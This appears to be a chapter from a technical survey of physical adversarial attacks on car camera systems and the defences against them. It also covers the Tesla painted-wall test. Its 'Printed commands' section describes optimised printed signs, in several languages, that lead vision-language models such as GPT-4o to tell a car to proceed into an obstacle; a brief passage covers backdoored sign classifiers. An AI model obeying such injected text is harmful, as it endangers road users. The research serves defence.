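In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used an office projector to make neural networks miss a stop sign. They presented the work, whose name stands for short-lived adversarial perturbations, at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They computed the projected pattern much as Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers, by averaging over many simulated views of the sign, but they needed a new way to keep the colours realistic. Unlike a printer, which can put black ink on a red sign, a projector can only add light, so it cannot make any part of the sign darker. Red paint also absorbs most blue and green light, so the projector can produce only shades of red there, but it can produce a wider range of colours, including blues, on the white lettering.

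The colour the camera records also depends on the projector's strength and distance, the surrounding light, the sign's material and the camera's exposure. The team measured the combined effect instead of modelling each cause. It projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, one for every combination of three levels of red, green and blue, and filmed the results. It then trained a small neural network P on these measurements to predict the recorded colour from the paint's colour s and the projected colour p. The network's error was below 1% per colour channel.

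The search for a pattern then minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over the simulated views:

score for "stop sign" on P(s, p) + λ × size of the change + differences between neighbouring areas

The software can calculate how a slight change in p would alter the predicted colour, and how that change in colour would alter the score. It can therefore improve the projected picture step by step, using only colours that the projector can produce on that paint.

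### Why ambient light sets the limit

Illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, is measured in lux. The projector added about 800 lux of white light to the sign. When the ambient light was 120 lux, a fully lit area of the sign received 920 lux and an unlit area 120, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. At 600 lux, the ratio was 1,400 to 600, or 2.3 to 1. On a sunny day, which Lovisotto and colleagues put at about 18,000 lux, the ratio would be 1.04 to 1 and the pattern would practically vanish. The camera can't restore the contrast by shortening its exposure, because that dims the projected light and the daylight equally.

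Indoors, the team filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to the side. These are the shares of frames in which each network failed to report it, with a pattern computed on that same network:

| Network | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 57.5% |

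Eykholt and colleagues had already fooled two of the four networks, the classifiers GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, with stickers. All four recognised the unaltered sign well, apart from a few misses by LISA-CNN. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, resisted the attack best and sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, but it took up to 14 times as long per image as YOLOv3.

A clear sky at sunrise or sunset gives about 400 lux and an overcast one about 40, so the attack suits dusk, dawn and very dark days. The team ran its road test shortly before sunset, at 120 lux, with a car approaching at 10 to 15 km/h. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77% of frames. The recording stopped about 7 metres from the sign, when the sign left the camera's view. A car at 15 km/h can stop in under 2 metres, so the drive alone doesn't show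 that a car would have run the sign. The indoor tests covered those last metres, and Mask R-CNN was the network that recovered there.

Patterns computed on YOLOv3 also hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested at 120 lux. This result excludes frames from beyond 6 metres, where the service missed most unaltered signs too. The same patterns had no effect on GTSRB-CNN.

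SentiNet, a defence that looks for a small area with unusual influence on the label, missed more than nine in ten of the projections because they cover the whole sign. Adversarial training did much better, cutting the attack's per-frame success rate at 120 lux from almost 100% to 20% on GTSRB-CNN and to 0.06% on LISA-CNN. It lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by less than half a percentage point. The team did not recompute its patterns against the retrained networks, although attacks recomputed in this way had defeated earlier defences.

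### An infrared spot that only the camera records

Digital camera sensors respond to infrared light just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks this light because it distorts colours. Without that filter, some infrared passes through the red, green and blue filters over the pixels and appears in the picture as purple, magenta or orange.

In *Invisible Reflections* (NDSS 2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited car cameras that lack the infrared filter. They shone an infrared laser from the roadside onto a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, making a round spot that people can't see. To choose its position, size and brightness, they photographed a range of spots, subtracted the picture of the unlit sign from each, and used software to estimate how spots of intermediate size and brightness would look. They could then add simulated spots to any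 picture of the sign and search for the spot that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct label. The attack doesn't control which wrong label the network outputs.

Indoors, from 3 metres, the optimised spots fooled every network in every trial. As a control, the team aimed the laser at random parts of the sign. On the stop sign, random spots succeeded in only 0% to 20% of trials, so the computed position mattered. On the speed limit sign, they succeeded in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the network, meaning that some networks failed whenever a bright spot covered part of the sign.

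Other indoor results were less favourable to the attacker. A spot computed for YOLOv3 at 6 metres worked at that distance but failed completely at 4, 5 and 7 metres. Attacks on one stop-sign classifier succeeded far less often once the room was brighter than 230 lux, probably because a purple spot stands out less on red than on white.

The outdoor tests used two automotive cameras. The manufacturer had fitted one with an infrared filter, which the team removed. With the other camera stationary in front of the sign, the attack succeeded in every trial by night and by day, although the laser had to be closer to the sign in the daytime. The team then drove towards the signs from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The classifiers misread the stop sign in 80% to 100% of frames and the speed limit sign in at least 99%.

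"Daytime" here meant an average of 982 lux, about one-eighteenth of the sunny-day figure in *SLAP*. Sato and colleagues expect the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the laser is powerful enough to be dangerous. The classifiers also received the sign already cropped from the frame, a setup Lu and colleagues had objected to in 2017. One detector that processed whole frames failed throughout the drives, but YOLOv3's indoor results suggest that others would not.

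### Looking for speckle

The certified patch defences described earlier are designed for attacks that cover only part of an image, as an infrared spot does, but the one Sato and colleagues tried was unreliable on speed limit signs. That defence, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of the image in turn and certifies a label if it stays the same throughout. It assumes that an object is still recognisable when partly covered, which is true of a dog with one ear covered, but a speed limit sign with a digit covered may look like a different speed limit. On the two networks tested, PatchCleanser certified wrong labels for 21% and 29% of unaltered speed limit signs.

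The team proposed a detector based on the physics of laser light instead. The waves in a laser beam are in step. When they bounce off a slightly rough surface, they reinforce one another in some places and cancel out in others, producing a grainy pattern called speckle. The detector first selects the parts of the sign showing the false colours that infrared produces in that camera. It then keeps only the fine detail there, where brightness changes abruptly from pixel to pixel, and raises an alarm if this detail makes up more than 1% of the selected area. Real signs rarely contain that much fine detail because they are mostly flat colour.

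During the day, the detector caught 72 of 75 attacked signs and wrongly flagged 2 of 75 genuine ones. At night, it caught 69 and wrongly flagged 5. The paper's list of contributions gives the daytime detection rate of 96% alongside the night-time false-alarm rate of 6.7%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag one genuine sign in fifteen, which is far too many for ordinary driving, though the sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely.

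### Infrared without a laser

A detector that looks for speckle misses any infrared source that doesn't produce it. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, replaced the laser with an infrared lamp behind a printed transparent film, which casts a pattern of light and dark squares over the whole sign. This let them choose which wrong label the classifier gave. In drives at 30 km/h, again in fairly dim surroundings (about 1,000 lux), the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames and a speed limit as a lower one in 98%. In the team's simulations with German signs, the success rate for lowering a speed limit fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to less than half at 5,000.

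Zimmer and colleagues' own detector counts the separate shapes in the image, because the squares break a sign into many more pieces than it normally has. The detector missed 2% of attacks and rejected no genuine signs in photographs from a stationary camera, but missed 25% of attacks and rejected about 3% of genuine signs in recordings from the moving car. The team set a different threshold for each case using the same images it tested on, so a car with one fixed threshold would probably do worse.

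*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) described a third source, a spinning bar of infrared lights mounted in front of the sign. The bar turns fast enough for the camera to record a glowing disc, while people see through it as they would through the blades of a fan. With the bar spinning but the lights off, the networks read nearly every sign correctly, so the bar itself caused few errors. With the lights on, the researchers drove past a speed limit sign five times in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Seven classifiers misread it in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the classifier and the run. In tests on a stop sign with a stationary camera, the lights fooled the detector Faster R-CNN in only one of eight combinations of pattern and distance.

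The disc forms only if the camera's exposure lasts at least one full turn of the bar. Exposures in bright daylight are much too short for that, so the attack works only at dusk and at night.

### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Bright light and short exposures favour a different attack, which exploits how the camera scans an image. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another from top to bottom. Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to start exposing all 1,000 rows, and a sign fills 100 of them. The camera starts recording the top of the sign 2 milliseconds before the bottom. If a lamp lighting the sign switches from red to blue in between, the sign comes out red above and blue below. The flicker is too fast for people to perceive, so they see a steady light.

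In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe GhostStripe, a system that uses flickering light to create stripes in the camera's image and make a classifier misread signs. The stripes drift across the image unless the flicker is synchronized with the camera's frame rate. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so a roadside sensor has to measure the car's distance and adjust the timing continuously. Even then, the attacker can't predict which wrong label the classifier will produce. To choose the label, the attacker needs a second sensor clipped to the power cable of the victim's camera, which someone has to get into the car to install.

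In outdoor tests on partly cloudy days at about 10 km/h, the version without access to the car made the classifier misread a stop sign in 81.5% of frames on average when the team knew the network's internals, and in 73.4% when they didn't. The version with the clipped-on sensor produced the label the team had chosen in about 83% of frames. The 94% and 97% success rates highlighted in the paper come from the best runs. Stripes timed at random had almost no effect.

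### Shadows, reflective patches and fluorescent ink

A shadow can darken parts of a sign, which a projector cannot do because it only adds light. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) treats shadows as an attack that people would mistake for a natural effect. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) reports that shadows computed without knowledge of a recognition network's internals misled it both in edited images and on real objects. However, a shadow cast by the sun moves during the day, so the attacker's pattern would stay in place only briefly. The survey also describes an attack on shadow-removal networks, so removing shadows with software is not a secure defence.

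*WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024) proposes patches that take effect at night. They are made of retroreflective material, which returns light towards its source, so they send a car's headlight beam back to the car and its camera. The abstract calls the attack stealthy and particularly effective at night. However, the patches are stealthy mainly by day and to bystanders, because the driver sits close to the headlights and would see much the same bright patch as the camera.

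*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) uses transparent ink that glows when an attacker shines invisible ultraviolet light on it. The attacker can design the ink pattern to make the system miss a sign, report one that isn't there or misread a real one. The unlit ink is also hard to see, but the glow is visible.

*FIGhost* (2025) uses similar ink for a different kind of attack. The attacker first tampers with the network so that it misreads any sign marked with a red heart that resembles graffiti. This backdoor is a weakness in how the network was built, and a network without it would probably read the sign correctly.

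### How the methods compare

| Attack | What people can see | Driving tests | Surrounding light | Equipment at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues, projector | The pattern on the sign | 10–15 km/h, from 18 m | Mostly fails at 600 lux | Projector, 2 m from the sign |
| Sato and colleagues, infrared laser | Nothing on the sign | 5–13 km/h, from 12 m | Worked at 982 lux | Laser, up to 25 m from the sign |
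| Zimmer and colleagues, infrared lamp | Nothing on the sign | 10–30 km/h, from 30 m | Worked at about 1,000 lux | Lamp, 2 m from the sign |
| Kühr and colleagues, spinning lights | A device like a fan | Up to 10 km/h, from 30 m | Dim light or night | Device on the sign |
| Guo and colleagues, flickering lamp | A lamp that seems steady | 10–30 km/h, from over 25 m | Worked on partly cloudy days | Lamp and distance sensor |

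Four of the attacks in the table light the sign, and the spinning display sits in front of it. Because the sign doesn't move, the attacker doesn't have to aim at the car, whereas attacks that shine light straight into a camera or a LiDAR have to follow a moving target a few centimetres wide. Only GhostStripe needs to know where the car is. None of the drives exceeded 30 km/h. At higher speeds an attack would have to start working from further away, where the sign looks smaller and the added light is weaker.

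Once the light is off, a police officer inspecting the sign would find nothing wrong with it. But the equipment has to stand near the sign, or hang on it, while the car passes. An infrared attack would also leave a coloured blotch on any footage the car saved, which would be hard to explain in any other way.

All five teams measured errors in research networks, and the only commercial software they fooled was Google's image-recognition service. None of them tested the sign recognition of a car on sale, which tracks signs and keeps them in memory. Ma and colleagues reported the best recent result on such cars, 97%, using printed posters. Zimmer and colleagues informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla of their findings, but no one has publicly tested whether any car from these companies would misread a sign under infrared light.

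### Filters and shutters

An infrared filter on the camera is a simple remedy for the infrared attacks. Kühr and colleagues photographed their spinning display using the same sensor with and without a filter. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter but read every image taken with it correctly, because the display no longer appeared. The filter would stop the laser and the lamp for the same reason, whatever pattern they cast and whichever network the car uses.

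Zimmer and colleagues note that carmakers have reasons to leave out the infrared filter, since it adds cost, weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. They also describe new sensors that imitate the filter's effect on colour by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night. Such a sensor might protect a car in daylight, when infrared attacks are already weak, but leave it exposed to them after dark.

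An infrared filter doesn't stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a second display with coloured lights, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs caused misreadings in every frame from 5 to 20 metres. The filter also can't stop attacks that use a projector, a shadow, a reflective patch or glowing ink, because they change the visible light that the camera needs to read the sign. An ultraviolet filter on the camera wouldn't help against the ink, because the ink has already turned the ultraviolet into visible light.

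*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes a software defence called inpainting, which replaces the affected part of the image with the network's prediction of what belongs there. This is reasonable for a stop sign, because the rest of the octagon identifies it. If the light has covered the first digit of a speed limit, however, the replacement digit is only a guess, and a wrong one would give the car the wrong limit.

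GhostStripe depends on a camera shutter that exposes the rows of an image one after another. A global shutter exposes all rows at the same moment, so a flickering lamp tints the whole sign evenly and no stripes form. Exposing the rows in random order would scatter the stripes. Either change requires a different camera, and Guo and colleagues doubt that every manufacturer would accept the cost. A longer exposure also works, because neighbouring rows then record nearly the same light. At every distance in their laboratory, an exposure of 1/250 of a second stopped the attack from producing the label the attacker had chosen, but a moving car usually needs exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid blur.

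A second camera with a different lens or exposure would record different stripes from the same lamp, but this helps only if the software compares the two images. Guo and colleagues point out that Baidu's Apollo gives priority to one camera when it reads traffic lights and keeps the other as a backup. If a system read signs the same way, an attacker would need to fool only the main camera.

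## Printed photographs: people on posters, signs in advertisements and a wall painted as a road

Photographs of people appear beside roads, in shop windows and on buses, and a car's vision system can mistake them for pedestrians even though nobody meant to deceive it. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, encountered this problem while building a collection of training images. They drove through 31 European cities with a camera behind the windscreen and labelled more than 238,000 people by hand. They put posters of people and reflections in shop windows in a separate class. Clothes, pictures of people and reflections were among the main things that their best detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, wrongly marked as pedestrians.

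A stricter confidence threshold reduces false alarms in general, but it works less well on those caused by pictures and reflections of people. These made up a growing share of the remaining false alarms as the threshold rose, so the detector's confidence in them must have been unusually high. This is a problem for driver assistance, which runs at strict settings. Braun and colleagues considered it acceptable for such a system to find about 90% of pedestrians, as long as it almost never raised a false alarm. They counted pictures and reflections together, so their study gives no error rate for posters alone.

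*bAdvertisement*, the Ben-Gurion group's 2022 study of printed advertisements, shows one research detector mistaking people on a billboard for real people and another making the same mistake with a person in a bus advertisement. It also describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt. Nobody seems to have counted how often production cars brake for photographs of people.

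According to the study, a person pictured on a bus makes little difference, because the car should slow down for the bus anyway. That reasoning applies to a bus directly ahead in the same lane, but not to a bus parked at the kerb or to a billboard, which gives a car no reason to slow down.

### What gives a photograph away

Because a camera doesn't measure distance, a large picture far away can look the same as a small object nearby. The formula given earlier for signs, s = f × L / D, also applies to people. With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre pedestrian 20 metres away and a 5.1-metre figure on a billboard 60 metres away are both 85 pixels tall in the image. A detector that processes one frame at a time and looks for heads, shoulders and legs finds them in both.

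Position in the image helps to distinguish the real pedestrian from the figure on the billboard. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, the pedestrian's feet appear 70 pixels below the horizon. If the billboard figure's feet are 4 metres above the ground, they appear 43 pixels above the horizon, which is impossible for someone standing on a flat road. This check is less reliable on a hilly road.

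The two images also grow at different rates as the car approaches. After the car has driven 5 metres, the pedestrian is 15 metres away and 113 pixels tall, while the billboard figure is 55 metres away and 93 pixels tall. A system can use the growth rate and the car's speed to calculate each figure's distance and then its true size, which for the billboard figure is three times that of a person.

Neither check works on a life-size poster at street level, such as one in a bus shelter. The car then has to use parallax, the faster shift of nearby things that GhostBusters measures. At 20 metres, though, parallax barely distinguishes a pedestrian from a flat picture. If one arm is 30 centimetres closer to the camera than the body, and both are 150 pixels from the centre of the image, driving one metre forward shifts the arm by 8.0 pixels and the body by 7.9. The difference grows to about one pixel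 at 8 metres, but that is late to start braking.

The background is more useful for telling a printed person from a real one, because a background printed on a poster appears to move with the figure as the camera moves. However, the wall behind a real person leaning against it also appears to move with them, and a system that dismissed everyone leaning against a wall would be dangerous.

The remaining cue is context, since people on posters are often cut off at the waist, surrounded by a frame or overlaid with lettering. GhostBusters also uses a sign's surroundings to assess it, and a similar network could do the same for people. It would need many labelled pictures of people, and the separate class in the EuroCity collection supplies some. A wrong rejection is far more dangerous here than with signs, because the car would ignore a real pedestrian standing in front of an advertisement.

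### A speed limit among the lottery numbers

*bAdvertisement* describes a way to exploit this weakness deliberately. The attacker breaks into a computer at a printing house and alters an advertisement before it is printed, so that part of it resembles a road sign. The printer and the advertiser then unknowingly put up the altered advertisement, so the attacker never has to go near the road. The researchers expected printing houses to be easier targets than digital billboards, whose owners had been warned by the group's earlier work.

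The target was again the Mobileye 630 PRO, the add-on unit that had read projected signs in 2019. The researchers confirmed that it accepted signs in the wrong colours. They also projected signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h, and the unit read the signs as real. It could therefore mistake any round shape containing a plausible number for a sign, wherever the shape appeared.

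The researchers picked a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers already looked much like speed limit signs. They changed a 35 to 30, since the Mobileye unit recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h signs. Then they stuck the print to the back of a car, to imitate an advertisement on a bus, and followed it around a closed car park in a Renault fitted with the unit. The unit displayed a limit of 30 km/h, and in a second demonstration it displayed 50.

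The second result is more interesting because the researchers had not altered the 50, which was one of the lottery numbers in the original advertisement. An unaltered copy of the advertisement on a real bus might well have caused the unit to make the same mistake.

The study reports these as demonstrations and gives no success rate over repeated drives. It describes cars slowing down or speeding up in response, but the Mobileye 630 PRO can only inform the driver, so this is a prediction about other systems. The researchers also call the change unobservable to humans but did not test this on anyone. Most drivers would probably miss it, though someone looking for the number 35 might notice it.

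*bAdvertisement* suggests sensors such as LiDAR as one defence, but they would do little because a real sign is flat too. It also proposes a shared database in which cars report the position and content of the signs they pass. A car could then ignore a 30 km/h sign that no other car had reported, although an attacker could send false reports or make the car miscalculate its position.

A simpler check would have caught this particular demonstration by testing whether the sign got closer as the car drove forward, as a real sign does. The lottery advertisement stayed roughly the same distance ahead while both vehicles were moving. The check fails when the vehicle carrying the advertisement stops, and it can't detect a sign printed on a billboard, which also stays in place.

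### A wall that looks like the road

If a car mistakes a poster of a person for a real person, at worst it brakes for nothing. A picture of an empty road can also hide the solid object it covers, and a car that is fooled by it will hit that object. Recognising more kinds of object doesn't help, because the picture shows nothing that the car should stop for.

In a video published in March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y, which detected obstacles only with cameras, towards a foam wall printed with a photograph of the road behind it. Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, was on, and the car went through the wall at about 40 mph (64 km/h) without braking. A Lexus RX with a Luminar LiDAR stopped in front of the wall, because LiDAR measures the distance to the foam whatever is printed on it.

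The wall was the last of six tests. The other five used a child-sized dummy, as OC3D's *YouTuber defeats Tesla Autopilot in cartoonish fashion* lists them:

| Test | Tesla Model Y on Autopilot | Lexus with LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy standing in the road | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Dummy moving into the road | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Dummy in fog | Hit it | Avoided it |
| Dummy in heavy rain | Hit it | Avoided it |
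| Dummy in front of bright lights | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Wall with a picture of the road | Hit it | Avoided it |

Rivard (2025) reports these results in *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* and adds that the Lexus usually stopped well short. The results come from a video made to entertain, not from a count over many runs. Electrek, in *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, considered the fog and rain tests more relevant than the wall, which is fair, since drivers often meet fog and rain. PetaPixel, in *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* (2025), asked who would put up a photograph of a road.

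A similar failure occurred without a photograph in 2016, when a Tesla driver died after his car failed to brake for a truck trailer crossing its path. According to ZME Science, the system had mistaken the bright white trailer for open sky.

### The dispute over the video

Tesla's supporters first claimed that Autopilot had been off. Rober answered by posting raw footage. Hawkins (2025) went through the accusations one by one in *Mark Rober’s Tesla video was more than a little weird* and concluded that the footage showed Autopilot engaged a few seconds before the crash. A car travelling at 40 mph covers about 36 metres in two seconds and needs roughly 23 metres to stop on a dry road, so the Tesla had room to stop after Rober switched the system on. Electrek pointed out that the car's automatic emergency braking didn't react either.

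The same footage showed Autopilot switching off 17 frames before the impact. Rober wrote that he did not know why and that his feet "weren't touching the brake or gas". At the usual 24 to 30 frames a second, 17 frames last 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, and the car covers 10 to 13 metres in that time. By then the car was too close to stop, so Autopilot switching off doesn't explain why it hit the wall.

It revived an older suspicion that Tesla designed Autopilot to hand back control just before a crash to avoid blame. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had found in 2022 that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact in 16 crashes with stationary emergency vehicles. Electrek calls the practice shady. Hawkins notes that the regulator found no evidence of bad intent, and that Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within five seconds of it. Under that rule,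 switching off half a second early would not keep a crash out of the figures.

Tesla North's *Busted* (2025), an article on a Tesla fan site, reported that viewers had noticed Rober engaging Autopilot at 39 mph in the published video but at 42 mph, and closer to the wall, in the raw footage. He had evidently filmed more than one take. Hawkins found this unremarkable for a YouTube video, but viewers can't tell how many runs there were or whether they all ended the same way. The cartoon-shaped hole that the car left was also clearly cut in advance, which improved the picture but could hardly have affected the braking.

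Luminar's part in the video is a more substantial problem. The company lent Rober the Lexus, had previously run its own tests against Teslas, and promoted the video on its website before removing the promotion. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that one critic, Kevin Paffrath, alleged that Luminar had paid Rober. In his notes to the video, Rober thanks Luminar for the car and states that "no compensation was given". Whether or not he was paid, he was comparing a product on sale with a test vehicle supplied by the maker of the sensor that performed better. The two cars also differed in software, not only in sensors. Running the Lexus again with its LiDAR switched off would have shown how much of the difference in results was due to the LiDAR.

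Many critics, including the robotics writer Brad Templeton, said that Rober should have tested Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), instead of Autopilot. Despite its name, FSD also needs constant supervision. On Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas (2025), a reader objected that a great many Teslas on the road were not new. Templeton replied that nobody should expect a driver-assistance system like Autopilot to cope with such a wall, and that Rober had therefore gone to great effort to test something that no longer mattered.

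Both have a point, because they are answering different questions. The test is good evidence about what some cars in everyday use will fail to notice, but poor evidence about what cameras can do in principle. Hawkins replied that FSD uses the same cameras and might have made the same mistake, but finding out would require testing it.

### The same wall with newer software

Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, did so within days. He first drove a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older computer (Hardware 3) towards a similar wall with FSD engaged. Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025) gives the software version as 12.5.4.2. A truck stood behind this wall, so Paul could not let the car drive through and had to brake hard himself on every run. When he then crept forward, the car's display showed no wall until the bumper was almost touching it, according to his commentary quoted by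 Futurism.

He then repeated the test in a 2025 Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13. This time the display showed an obstacle early and the car stopped by itself. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall*, reports the same result over several runs. He notes that Hardware 4 cars have cameras that capture more detail and that the newer software processes their images at full resolution.

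The Model Y's failures settle the argument about FSD, at least for that version, because the more advanced system also missed the wall. The Cybertruck's success shows that a car can detect such a wall with cameras alone. Software could do this by comparing successive frames, since everything printed on a wall is the same distance away. As the car drives from 40 metres to 20 metres from the wall, a printed hill doubles in apparent size, while a real hill a kilometre away would grow by only 2%. The software could use this difference to detect the wall, provided that it looks for surfaces and not only for objects it can recognise.

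Whether the Cybertruck worked this way is unknown. It may have stopped only because the picture stood out from its surroundings, since MotorBiscuit reports that Paul ran the Cybertruck in the evening and that the wall's colours matched daylight. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions the same objection. Driving both cars at the same hour would have tested this explanation. MotorBiscuit describes two Cybertruck runs, and a car that detected the wall only half the time would have a one in four chance of stopping twice. Carscoops notes that Paul did not repeat the tests with a dummy or in rain, where Rober's results had more bearing on ordinary driving.

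Tesla has replaced the software in both cars since then. By August 2026 its newest version was 14.3.7 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*), and Hardware 3 cars had received a reduced version called v14.1 Lite. The 2025 results therefore don't carry over directly, and nobody appears to have repeated the wall test on these versions. The older cars still seem to miss obstacles. *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) describes an owner's car driving over a log at 32 mph (51 km/h), although this is one driver's account and the log wasn't disguised.

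### Printed commands

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures together with written instructions and answers in words. Developers hope that these models can use general knowledge to handle situations too rare to appear in the training data. The models can also read, so an attacker no longer needs to imitate a traffic sign if the car will follow whatever is written on a sign.

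Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. In their driving test, which followed a research system called DriveLM, the model received pictures from six cameras around a car and chose an action. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, the model often still chose to stop when someone held up a sign telling the car to proceed. When the same word was shown in different colours, the model told the car to go.

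The team therefore searched for signs that worked reliably. First, a language model suggested short commands, and the software pasted each one into a set of pictures and recorded how the target model answered. The language model used those answers to improve its next suggestions. A second search then chose the wording and colours together by trying random combinations, keeping the most successful and testing similar ones. This search needed no access to the target model's internal workings, but the attacker must be able to send the model pictures, and the team assumed that the attacker also knows the developer's written instructions to it.

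The sign's wording mattered more than its colours, but optimising both worked best. In another task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 25.5% of pictures when the sign had well-chosen words in plain colours, in 6.3% when it had optimised colours but poorly chosen words, and in 72.8% when both were optimised.

For a physical test, the team printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car whose way was blocked by a second one. The right answer was to stop. These are the shares of pictures in which each model answered "proceed":

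| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the vehicle ahead | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The rates measure the models' answers to photographs taken under varied conditions, not collisions. The pictures without an attack contained no sign at all, so the test doesn't show how the models would have responded to a sign with harmless text. InternVL2.5's rate overstates the sign's effect because the model made many mistakes without it. On driving scenes that the search had not used, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer in 51.3% of pictures with the sign and 33.1% of those without it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 81.9% and 2.1%. Burbano and colleagues attribute the gap between the models to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read can make this attack stronger.

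GPT-4o also generated explanations for its answers. In one case it described the vehicle ahead, read the sign on it and identified that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one is consistent with the measured results. It also shows how the attack differs from stickers on a stop sign, because the model recognised everything in the picture correctly but treated a stranger's sign as a traffic rule. The Mobileye that took a lottery number for a speed limit made a similar mistake, since it read the number, 50, correctly.

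People can read these signs too, and might report them. The team found that commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by understand.

Nobody has shown this attack on a car that people can buy, and newer models may respond differently. Defending against it by ignoring all written text would make the car worse at driving, because road workers sometimes direct traffic with hand-held signs, which Burbano and colleagues point out cars already struggle with. Accepting only authenticated signs would have a similar drawback, because a car on a public street can't know in advance who may need to direct it. The researchers conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation, but they don't specify how. A partial defence is an emergency brake that works separately from the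 language model and ignores text. It would stop the car regardless of the sign, as long as its own sensors detect the obstacle.

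## What LiDAR, radar and maps can confirm or refute

A separate emergency braking system can counter a misleading picture only if its sensor measures something the picture doesn't change. Each point in a LiDAR point cloud shows that there is a surface at a certain distance and that nothing solid blocked the laser pulse on the way there. The second fact is often more useful for detecting a fake.

### Four fakes and what each sensor measures

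Suppose a LiDAR sits 1.8 metres above a flat road and a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead. A pulse aimed at the pedestrian's chest, 1.2 metres up, drops 0.6 metres on the way and returns from 20 metres. If the pedestrian is only a projection on the asphalt, the same pulse reaches the road at 60 metres. A return from there shows that no chest was in the way. Pulses aimed lower hit the road sooner, just behind where the legs would be. Asphalt reflects little light back at such shallow angles, so some pulses may not return at all, and a missing return is inconclusive. But enough returns from bare road show that no pedestrian is there.

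The LiDAR points from a poster of a pedestrian all lie in one plane. A real person's face, chest and arms differ in depth by 20 centimetres or more, which a typical LiDAR can detect because it measures distance to within a few centimetres. It can therefore tell the two apart at 20 metres, where a camera gets almost no help from parallax. It can also distinguish a person leaning against a poster, because their body sticks out from it. Flatness shows only that the figure isn't a person, so the car still has to stop if the board carrying the picture stands in the lane.

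When a wall is painted to look like a road, every LiDAR pulse that hits it returns from the same plane, however far the painted road appears to extend. The LiDAR-equipped Lexus in Mark Rober's video was receiving these returns when it stopped.

Stickers don't change a sign's position or outline, so LiDAR can confirm that a plate of the right size stands at the right height by the road, even if the camera's detector has missed it. Identifying the sign requires more information, as the next part explains.

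| Fake | LiDAR | Radar | Thermal camera | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered sign | Confirms a sign, can't reliably read it | May confirm an object, can't read it | Little use | Can supply the sign's meaning, if listed |
| Pedestrian projected on the road | Refutes it: bare road | Weak evidence against it | Usually refutes it: no body heat | No information |
| Poster of a pedestrian | Shows that it is flat | May confirm the board or its frame | Usually refutes it: no body heat | Little, unless it lists the billboard |
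| Wall painted as a road | Refutes the road: solid plane | Depends on the wall's material | May show a surface of even temperature | Wrongly supports the picture |

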